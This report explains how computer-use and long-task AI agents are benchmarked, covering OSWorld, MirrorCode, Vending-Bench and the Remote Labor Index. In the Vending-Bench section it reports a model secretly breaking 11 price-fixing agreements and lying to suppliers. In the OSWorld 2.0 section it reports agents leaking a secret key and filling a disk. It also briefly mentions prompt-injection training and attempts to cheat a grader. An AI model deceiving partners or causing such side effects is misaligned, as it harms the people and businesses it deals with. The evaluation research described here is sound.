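Simulated software can supply more practice. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) uses an image generator to produce the screens that an agent sees as it acts. Training on the resulting trajectories raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 31.7% to 57.1%. The model's accuracy on icons doubled, but only to 32.9%. Because this compares the same model before and after training, it is good evidence that practice with simulated interfaces improves grounding. *CUA-Universe* (2026) provides practice with both the screen and commands, so that agents can learn when to switch between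 them.

Simulations can also teach a model to resist prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or email contains instructions to do something the user never asked for. Anthropic puts such instructions into simulated pages and programs during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for refusing to follow them.

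## How is computer use tested?

A test of grounding can mark each click right or wrong, but a whole task can usually be done correctly in several ways. An agent could remove a spreadsheet row through a menu, a keyboard shortcut or a script. Most tests of computer use therefore check only the result. The tester prepares a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that always starts from the same state, and lets the agent work until it stops. A script then inspects the files, settings or web pages the agent left.

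### From instruction to check

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a simple example from OSWorld. The virtual machine runs Ubuntu Linux and starts with a spreadsheet open at 260% zoom. The user complains that the cells are too big to click on and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The agent might click the minus sign beside the zoom slider, look at a new screenshot and declare the task finished. The script then reads the zoom level, and the agent passes if it is lower than before.

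Some of the scripts that check an agent's work are too lax. Epoch AI found that an agent could pass one task even if it clicked in the wrong place on the zoom bar and shrank the sheet to an unusable 10%. Other scripts are too strict. One task asks the agent to hire a car at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The script fails any agent that doesn't set both the pick-up and drop-off times to noon, though the instruction mentions no times.

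About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the feature the user wants. An agent passes one of these by saying that it can't do the task. These tasks guard against agents that always claim success, but they work only if the task's writer was right that it is impossible.

### OSWorld and its repairs

Xie, Zhang and colleagues released OSWorld in April 2024 with 369 tasks in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. Most testers leave out eight tasks that need a Google account. According to systems-analysis.ru, people completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best combination of model and scaffold completed 12.24%.

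The OSWorld team spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before release, but users reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repair, which took about ten people two months. Many checks rejected correct work. For example, a script could fail a spreadsheet formula that differed from the expected one but gave the same result. The team had also thought it was impossible to make one change to the background of the code editor VS Code, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.

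Some tasks broke before the agent started. In one, the user asked the agent to paste a screenshot at the cursor. The set-up software had to open a document and press the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor was slow to load, the cursor ended up somewhere else.

Scores on the repaired test rose quickly. In July 2025 the best agent, CoACT-1, completed 60.76% of the tasks. DevStyler reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 later reached 75.0%, just above the human figure. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%.

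Beating 72% is less impressive than it sounds. The participants in the original study were college students, and some were probably learning programs such as GIMP as they went. They also worked on the unrepaired tasks, so some of their failures probably came from faults that the team has since fixed. XLANG Lab kept their score as the human figure for the repaired version.

The repairs also make it harder to compare agents over time, since an agent's score can rise because a faulty task was fixed. XLANG Lab reports that it mostly changed the checks, and reworded instructions only when it had to. But Epoch AI found that most instructions were reworded in July 2025, and about another 10% after that.

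### What a high OSWorld score means

In Epoch AI's review, one author went through every task and the other checked a sample. They concluded that an agent with a near-perfect score can do simple, realistic jobs in popular free programs on Linux. That ability is useful, but narrower than general computer use.

Most of the tasks take fewer than ten steps, counting each click, key press or piece of typing as one. The median is six, which is how many it takes to colour an image's background green. Only 12% take more than 20 steps, and 5% take more than 50. In one of the longest, which takes 104 steps, the agent marks multiple-choice English exams and enters the results in a spreadsheet. An agent that failed every task over 50 steps but passed the rest would still score about 95%.

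Many tasks require little use of the screen. About 15% need only a command line, such as a task to force-quit a frozen word processor. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and scripts. To fill every blank cell in a table with the value above it, for example, an agent only has to find out which file is open and run a few lines of Python. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though its scaffold hadn't given it a tool for running code.

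A high score may come partly from coding ability, which matters to a company whose old accounting program can be used only through the screen, but not to someone who just wants the blank cells filled. Fable 5's 86.0% comes from a leaderboard category that excludes agents with a separate channel for running code. That makes it better evidence of skill with the screen, though an agent in that category might still open a terminal window and type commands.

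Success often depends on guessing what the user meant, which is a valuable skill in an assistant but a different one from operating the software. One instruction asks the agent to align the first text box to the right on one slide, to the centre on the next and to the left on a third. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes are grouped, so it also isn't clear what counts as the first box. One Epoch AI author thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer.

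The paper reports serious errors in about 10% of tasks and describes that rate as normal for an AI benchmark. For example, one task requires calculating a price from a table, and its official answer is 24.93, but the correct answer is 25.27.

The best agents now score around 90%, so errors of this kind limit what the test can measure. The gap between Fable 5 and the top system is about 15 tasks, and 10% of OSWorld is about 36 tasks. XLANG Lab may have fixed some of the faults since the review, and lax checks raise scores, so agents could score above 90%. But OSWorld is close to saturation, and a difference of a few points between two leading agents is weak evidence of which is better at using a computer.

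### When the verdict is wrong

Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures in web browsing, office workflows and desktop control. About 23 of the failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In about 16 of those runs, the agent had done the task but the benchmark's check didn't detect it. In the other seven, the task itself was broken.

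If those rates held elsewhere, the score of an agent that failed 70% of its tasks should be about seven points higher, and the score of an agent that failed 10% should be about one point higher. The correction for strong agents could be larger, because they still fail broken tasks, which make up a growing share of failures as agents improve. Qian looked only at failures, so the audit can't show how often agents passed when they shouldn't have, as with the spreadsheet at 10% zoom.

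Among the genuine failures, poor planning and poor checking of results were more common than misplaced clicks. A script that scores only the end result can't distinguish these causes, because an agent that clicked the wrong menu and one that misread the instruction both get zero.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) grades the steps an agent completes along the way. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, about nine per task, and a language model judges whether the agent achieved each one. Dong used more than 67,000 human annotations to ground the evaluation. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

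Grading the steps gives a lower score than grading the result. One possible reason is that an agent can reach the right result without taking the expected steps, for instance by editing a file with a script. If so, the lower score partly reflects an unusual route rather than a failure. Grading the steps is better for finding out what to fix in an agent, but it is less fair than grading the result when an agent takes a different route.

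### Copies of websites and live websites

Websites are especially hard to test on because the tester usually controls neither the page nor the data behind it. WebArena, an early web benchmark, avoids this by running its own copies of common kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a service for sharing code. Every agent finds the same products in the shop and can place an order without spending real money. A script can then check the shop's database for the order.

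Online-Mind2Web tests agents on real websites rather than copies. Real sites have cookie notices, advertisements, slow pages, layouts that no test designer chose, and defences against bots. When XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld, it found that some shopping sites blocked the agent as a robot and that the car-hire site Budget.com had started showing CAPTCHAs. An agent working for real users will meet all of these, so testing it only on copies could make it look more useful than it is.

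Nobody can exactly repeat a test that uses live websites. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks relied on them. One is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend, and the right answer depends on the day. The task's checking script also looked for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page structure, so a redesign could make the task impossible to pass. Another task relied on a data export button that speedtest.net later removed. NBA.com restricts access by region, so two laboratories in different regions could run the same agent in the same week and get different scores.

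XLANG Lab kept some of these tasks working by changing them. It made some scripts check the address of the page instead of its structure, replaced the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek, and extended booking periods from four months to at least eight. After such a change, a score on the Ticketek version is not quite comparable with an earlier score on the SeatGeek version. To compare a new agent with an old one on live sites, a tester should run both at about the same time.

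Grading is also harder because a tester can't look inside an airline's database, so a person or a model often has to judge success from screenshots. Qian warns that the record of a run can omit the decisive visual evidence. The tester may also have to stop the agent before it pays for anything, which leaves the last and most consequential step untested.

### Longer work in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, with 108 workflows instead of hundreds of short tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that about 70% of the workflows take a skilled person more than an hour. About three-quarters of the workflows involve two or more programs or online services.

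The team built copies of 31 sites, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and a visa application portal, instead of using live ones. This means the test can't show whether a real bank would block the agent. The team also added some of the unpredictability of real work, in the same form for every agent. Messages arrive partway through some tasks, and on one booking page a pop-up moves while the agent is trying to use the site. For tasks with missing or contradictory information, a language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts.

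A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials and manuals, and took task ideas from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with professionals produced good tasks but were too expensive to do at scale. The workflows are therefore realistic, but mostly written by people who had studied the job rather than people who do it for a living.

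Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The checkpoints test the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order. Scripts do most of the grading. When a script can't judge something, such as whether an email is appropriate, a language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions. These answers determine 11.5% of the total score, and at most half of the score for any one task.

To find faulty checks, a coding agent wrote tests for the grading scripts, two people completed each task, and several leading agents tried it. The reviewers looked for correct work that would lose points and for ways to earn points without doing the task. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route, a script that checks only the places along the way would also accept a driving route.

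A check on the final state can still miss damage that its author didn't think of. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to the code-sharing service GitLab, along with a secret key that gave access to another service. In another, an agent saw that the machine had about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk. OSWorld 2.0 has separate safety checks for such side effects, but they don't affect the main score, so a harmful run could still score well.

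Even this test doesn't measure only skill at using the screen. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and programming interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 put about 37% into those and about 37% into using the screen. The two models can get similar scores with quite different skills.

### Binary and partial scores

OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores for each agent. Epoch AI defines the binary score as the percentage of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints it passes. An agent that files an expense claim with every receipt attached but one wrong amount gets no credit for that task in the binary score and nearly full credit in the partial score.

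Claude Opus 5, at its maximum reasoning effort, leads the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. It completed 44.33% of the tasks, which is its binary score. Its partial score, which also gives credit for checkpoints passed in unfinished tasks, is 77.67%. Completed tasks contribute 44.33 points to the partial score. The other 33.34 points come from the 55.67% of tasks that it didn't complete, so it passed about 60% of the checkpoints on those tasks, on average.

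The two numbers together also show that checkpoints within a task tend to succeed or fail together, as they would if one missed email led to several wrong entries later in a form. If Opus 5 had an independent 78% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would pass all of them on about one task in 800, but it did so on more than two in five.

Agents with similar partial scores can differ in how many tasks they finish. In the original experiments, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and completed 13.0% of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 48.9% and completed 18.2%. The difference in completion is only about six tasks, so it could be partly luck, but it fits the pattern that *OSWorld 2.0* reports across settings, where extra computation raised the strong agents' partial scores only a little but helped them finish more tasks.

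Task length affects the binary score most. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models plotted in the paper completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high. Some of this decline is expected because errors compound over more steps.

The binary score is also more sensitive to faulty checks, because a single wrong rejection fails the whole task. If each check had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting correct work, about 24% of perfect runs on a task with 27 checks would count as failures, while the partial score would fall by only one percentage point on average. The team's review should keep the real error rate low, but even rare faults can affect the binary score.

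The binary score is the better guide for someone deciding whether to hand over a job without checking the result. The partial score is better for comparing weak agents, which finish almost nothing, and for detecting improvement before agents can finish the work. It is a weaker measure of how useful the unfinished work is, because finding and correcting one wrong amount in a long claim may take a person almost as long as redoing the claim.

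### The newest results

In the June experiments, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. By early December, the best binary score on the leaderboard was Opus 5's 44.33%. Some of that improvement may come from changes to the test, since an August release altered tasks and grading.

The same model can have several scores. The leaderboard has a second entry for Opus 5 at maximum effort, with a binary score of only 31.43%, and gives no explanation for the difference. Steel.dev, a company that tracks published results, attributes this entry to a run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark. The other figures below come from Steel.dev's tracker and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

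| Model | Partial score | Binary score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.67% | 44.33% | Top leaderboard entry |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.31% | 31.43% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | – | Anthropic's average of five runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | – | Tasks that work without internet access |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | Tasks that work without internet access |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Tasks that work without internet access, best of three runs |
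| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's modified tasks and grading |

Opus 5's four partial scores span more than nine points, which is wider than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra in any row. Fable 5.1 has the highest partial score in the table, 77.9%, but Anthropic had changed the tasks and grading, so that score doesn't establish that Fable is ahead. Comparing Astra and Opus 5 on the tasks without internet access is fairer, because both models were tested on the same subset. Astra led by 2.4 points, but its score came from whichever effort setting did best.

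Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, but as of early December the leaderboard had no entries for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

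## How is work that lasts days or weeks tested?

Even the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0 usually take people less than a working day, and few of the tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take longer than that. Tests that last days or weeks are rare because they are expensive to build and run, and realistic work is hard to grade. Researchers avoid some of these problems by having agents rebuild existing programs, run simulated businesses, or redo jobs that freelancers have already completed for pay.

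### Why long tests are scarce

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a LessWrong post by a METR staff member, roughly estimates the cost for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people do every task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. The actual cost could be higher, because about half of people's attempts at METR's earlier software and research tasks failed and so didn't count.

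Building a test also takes months, and models improve in the meantime. The LessWrong post warns that models may saturate a new benchmark before its designers finish it. At the rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported, the best time horizon would grow tenfold in a year.

Running the agents is also expensive. Many software benchmarks allow an agent about $1–10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, even when the task would take a person weeks. An agent that runs out of money before finishing gets the same score as one that can't do the work. In one run Epoch AI describes, an agent worked for 19 days and cost $2,600. At prices like that, most testers can afford only a few tasks, which makes the scores noisy. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, luck typically moves its score by about nine percentage points on a 30-task test, compared with about three on a 300-task test.

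Grading is also difficult, because a script can check the number in a saved spreadsheet but not whether a client would like a floor plan. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade, which is one reason high scores can coexist with a modest economic impact. People can grade the rest, but slowly. One task in METR's November update was to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's own researchers had to score the designs and considered none of them useful.

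### Rebuilding a known program

In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026, an agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include file utilities, cryptography tools, and interpreters, which run code written in another language. The agent can run the original program any number of times, read its documentation, and study some example tests. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the code.

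The agent has to work out a structure for the whole program, because it has no source code to translate piece by piece. Epoch AI gives it a simple scaffold with a command line, a text editor and a tool that runs the example tests. The scaffold also summarises long runs so that they can continue.

An automatic grader runs hundreds or thousands of tests on each new program, which must exactly match the original's output on all of them, including error messages. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent so that it can't pass by looking up stored answers. The grader also copies the agent's code to a separate environment without the original program, so a new program that calls the original fails. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current scaffold.

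Having an original to copy removes several usual difficulties. The designers know the task is possible, because somebody has already written the program. They don't need experts to judge the result, because a computer can compare two pieces of text. If the documentation doesn't explain what a command does with an empty file, the agent can give the original program an empty file and see. The agent can also test its own work at any time, so an early mistake is much less likely to go unnoticed for days.

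Epoch AI's main example of success is Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2–17 weeks. Nobody timed an engineer doing the work, but even two 40-hour weeks would be more than five times as long as the model took.

This attempt failed, however, because MirrorCode requires programs to pass every test. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect, and most users would probably agree. Requiring a perfect score makes cheating and lucky passes less likely, but it also makes MirrorCode scores understate how much working software the agents produce.

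The best score was 56% in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in the newsletter Import AI, quotes the benchmark's makers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

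Epoch AI's leaderboard covers the 15 larger programs. Agents write each one in two languages, usually the popular Go and the much rarer Ada, and try each version three times. Each model therefore makes 90 attempts, each limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens. Testing one model would cost about $23,000 at gotree's price, or $234,000 at $2,600 per attempt. Even so, each program counts for nearly seven percentage points of the score, so a small lead may depend on a single program. The tests in the original paper had no time limit, so their scores can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's.

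MirrorCode's main weakness is that its programs are open source, so models were probably trained on the original code. When Epoch AI screened for memorisation, it found that agents had rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. Writing in Ada probably makes direct copying harder, though a model that has memorised a program's structure could reuse it in any language.

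Having the original program also removes a large part of the work a software team would normally do. A team building new software has to find out what users need, choose which features to leave out and notice when a requirement makes no sense. In MirrorCode, the people who wrote the original program made those decisions years ago.

### Running a simulated business

Vending-Bench, created by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, makes a task long by requiring an agent to make easy decisions over and over. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business, where it has to order stock, set prices and keep the machine full over runs that exceed 20 million tokens.

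The simplicity of the task makes failures easier to diagnose. When an agent fails to rebuild a large program, it may have lost track of its work or it may not have known how to write the program. An agent that fails to restock a vending machine almost certainly knows how, so it has probably lost track. For example, an agent might order drinks that will arrive on Thursday but come to believe that they arrived on Tuesday. It would then try to fill the machine from an empty storeroom, and it might wrongly blame the supplier and spend the next week arguing about the delivery.

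Errors of this kind were common in the original tests. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that every model had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop. These results are now out of date because newer models are better at staying coherent, but they were good evidence at the time that knowing how to do each step wasn't enough.

The successor lasts a simulated year and includes more of the problems that real businesses face. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent also has to negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it, and deal with delays and daily fees. A model's score is the average of five runs, which reduces the effect of one unusually good or bad year. The test has no natural maximum score, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, well above what models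 earned when the test came out.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) compete at running simulated vending machines. Each model ran a machine on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year and could email the others under a pseudonym. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This is much less than the $63,000 estimate, but that estimate was for a machine without rival agents, and competition usually pushes prices down.

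Opus 5's score is hard to interpret because of how it won. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own, broke 11 agreements in total and lied to suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol did not go as far, but it proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

To deceive several parties over a simulated year, an agent has to remember what it told each of them, so the result is evidence that Opus 5 could keep track of a long task. But the final balance also depends on skill at pricing and willingness to break a deal, so an honest agent with a better memory could finish with less money. A test that counts only money can also rank an agent first for conduct that would get a real business sued. OSWorld 2.0 has a similar limitation, since its main score leaves out harmful side effects.

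The simulation also limits an agent to problems that the simulated world can produce. A designer can include late deliveries and dishonest suppliers, but other problems may be impossible there. An agent that learns to do well may partly be learning how the simulation works.

### Doing a freelancer's job

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) got long, realistic tasks cheaply by buying work that people had already finished. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and collected 550 past projects for an average of $41 each, or about $23,000 in total. After adding some projects from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, they kept 240, which had taken professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000. The disadvantage is that the freelancers reported their own times, whereas METR times people as they work.

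The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, but a few took more than 100, and the average was 28.9. The agent gets the client's brief and the freelancer's starting files, and hands in its own version of the finished work.

Three human evaluators then independently judge whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design.

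Each judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, so judging one agent on all 240 projects takes about 137 hours. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they can recognise borderline work, because nearly everything the agents submitted was bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of submissions would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers did audit the submissions marked as successful. They expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

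The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The center, which developed the index with Scale AI, adjusted the judge until it accepted about as much work from older models as people did, but the judge then accepted far too much work from newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
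|---|---|---|
| Older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's submissions suggests why. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it. An AI judge that is poor at using such programs will miss the same faults as the agent it is grading. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may help to track progress, but it can't measure how much work a client would accept.

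Besides endurance, these projects test whether an agent can produce usable files and check its own work. In one, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold. The agent had to produce a 3D file that opened, include both pictures, and look at them closely enough to notice a badly shaped setting. Claude Fable 5 did much better on the ring than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were still too crude for a client to accept.

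Mazeika and colleagues grouped the reasons evaluators gave for rejecting the first agents' work. Poor quality affected 45.6% of submissions, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Files were corrupt, empty or unusable in 17.6%. In 14.8%, parts of the work didn't match, such as a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Some of these are failures to keep track of a long job, but others could happen in a ten-minute job if the agent can't see that a drawing looks childish or doesn't try to open the file it has just saved.

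The center's later analysis makes it even harder to treat the index as a test of task length. Models' success rates didn't fall on projects that take people longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current models failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. METR's method needs a downward curve to fit, so it can't produce a time horizon from this index.

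Scores have risen very quickly.

| Agent | Published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 240 projects, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% means an increase from six acceptable pieces of work to about 99. Better models don't account for all of that increase. By July the center was giving agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised the work before submission.

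### Comparing the designs

| | MirrorCode | Vending-Bench 2 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it long | One large program with many connected parts | A year of small, linked decisions | Commissioned work, half of it over 11.5 hours |
| Feedback during the work | Example tests and the original program | Sales, deliveries and the bank balance | None from the client |
| Who or what grades it | Exact comparison of outputs | The money earned | Three people |
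| Main weakness | Someone else has decided what to build | Profit mixes coherence with other skills | Many failures have little to do with length |

Results from mid-2026 suggest that a model's ability to check its work matters at least as much as the length of the task. Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode, where Epoch AI thinks the hardest programs would take an engineer months. The newer Opus 4.8 produced acceptable work on only 8.3% of the freelance projects, most of which took a professional a few days at most. The tests differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and coding is one of the things models do best. But an agent that can run a test after every code change has a great advantage over one that must judge for itself whether an animation looks right.

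A high MirrorCode score is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep a large project going when it can measure its own progress, but it is poor evidence about projects where nobody can say precisely what a correct result is. The Remote Labor Index covers that kind of work better, but a low score could mean either that the agent lost track of what it was doing or that it lacked a skill such as drawing. Vending-Bench is the best of these tests for finding agents that lose track of what they are doing, because so little else about the work is difficult. It also provides the least evidence about whether an agent could produce something that a customer would pay for.

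These tests include little of what makes long projects hard for people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team, and MirrorCode's requirements never change. Vending-Bench 2 has suppliers to deal with, but no manager who changes the plan partway through. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores rise on the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. But they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

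People also get better at a job over the weeks they spend on it, but the headline scores of these tests don't show whether agents do. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this directly by having models play the complicated board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had found little evidence that the models learned from earlier games.

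## How much of a score is due to the set-up rather than the model?

The scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts and grader all affect an agent's score, and together they can more than double it for the same model. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models on the same benchmarks, reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the leaderboard's own scaffold. The same model scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, and 95% after the leaderboard team corrected some grading errors.

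### Giving the model a fair chance

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can. With too little elicitation, a model may fail because its tools don't work or it runs out of tokens, and its score will understate its ability. But a tester who keeps adjusting the scaffold to suit particular tasks will get a score that the model couldn't match on new tasks.

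METR guards against this by choosing the scaffold on separate practice tasks, where it also fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each test task, about 1,000 runs in all, and afterwards checks whether the agent had enough tokens.

To check whether the token budget is holding a model back, METR recalculates the time horizon at lower token limits, counting every run that hadn't finished within the limit as a failure. If the horizon levels off well before the real limit, more tokens would probably not have helped. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The check isn't conclusive, since an agent that knows it has more tokens might plan its work differently.

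An outside tester may also not know the best way to run a new model. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically, but METR didn't independently verify this.

### Changing the scaffold

METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the basic agent loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Claude Code and Codex are commercial scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models.

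In February 2026 METR tested whether commercial scaffolds would give longer time horizons. It compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5, and found no statistically significant difference in either case. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time. The commercial scaffolds may have shown no advantage because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to reply.

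The CORE-Bench results look very different.

| Model | Leaderboard's scaffold (CORE-Agent) | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The older Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by nine points when both used CORE-Agent but lost by 36 when both used Claude Code. Opus 4.5's better result, with Claude Code, also cost less. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists $87 for the whole benchmark, while its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists $169 with CORE-Agent.

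The team wasn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. METR's result fits the second explanation better, because Opus 4.5 did about as well with plain ReAct as with Claude Code. But the two tests used different tasks, so this is only a guess.

Using one scaffold for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. On two other benchmarks, scaffolds built for the particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons, although the general-purpose one was usually cheaper.

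The differences persist with newer models. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.9% in Claude Code, so Astra's score is either twice Fable's or equal to it, depending on which Astra set-up is used for the comparison.

### Tokens and effort

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the token budget can change a time horizon severalfold. In its *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models' 80% horizon on short cybersecurity exercises was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

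A low token budget lowers scores most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions if the task takes an hour, and billions if it takes a week. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For the same models, released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which makes the doubling time more than a third shorter.

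METR, by contrast, quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and the model's time horizon barely changed. The two findings are compatible because METR started from 8 million tokens, more than three times AISI's lower budget, and AISI's tests included newer models.

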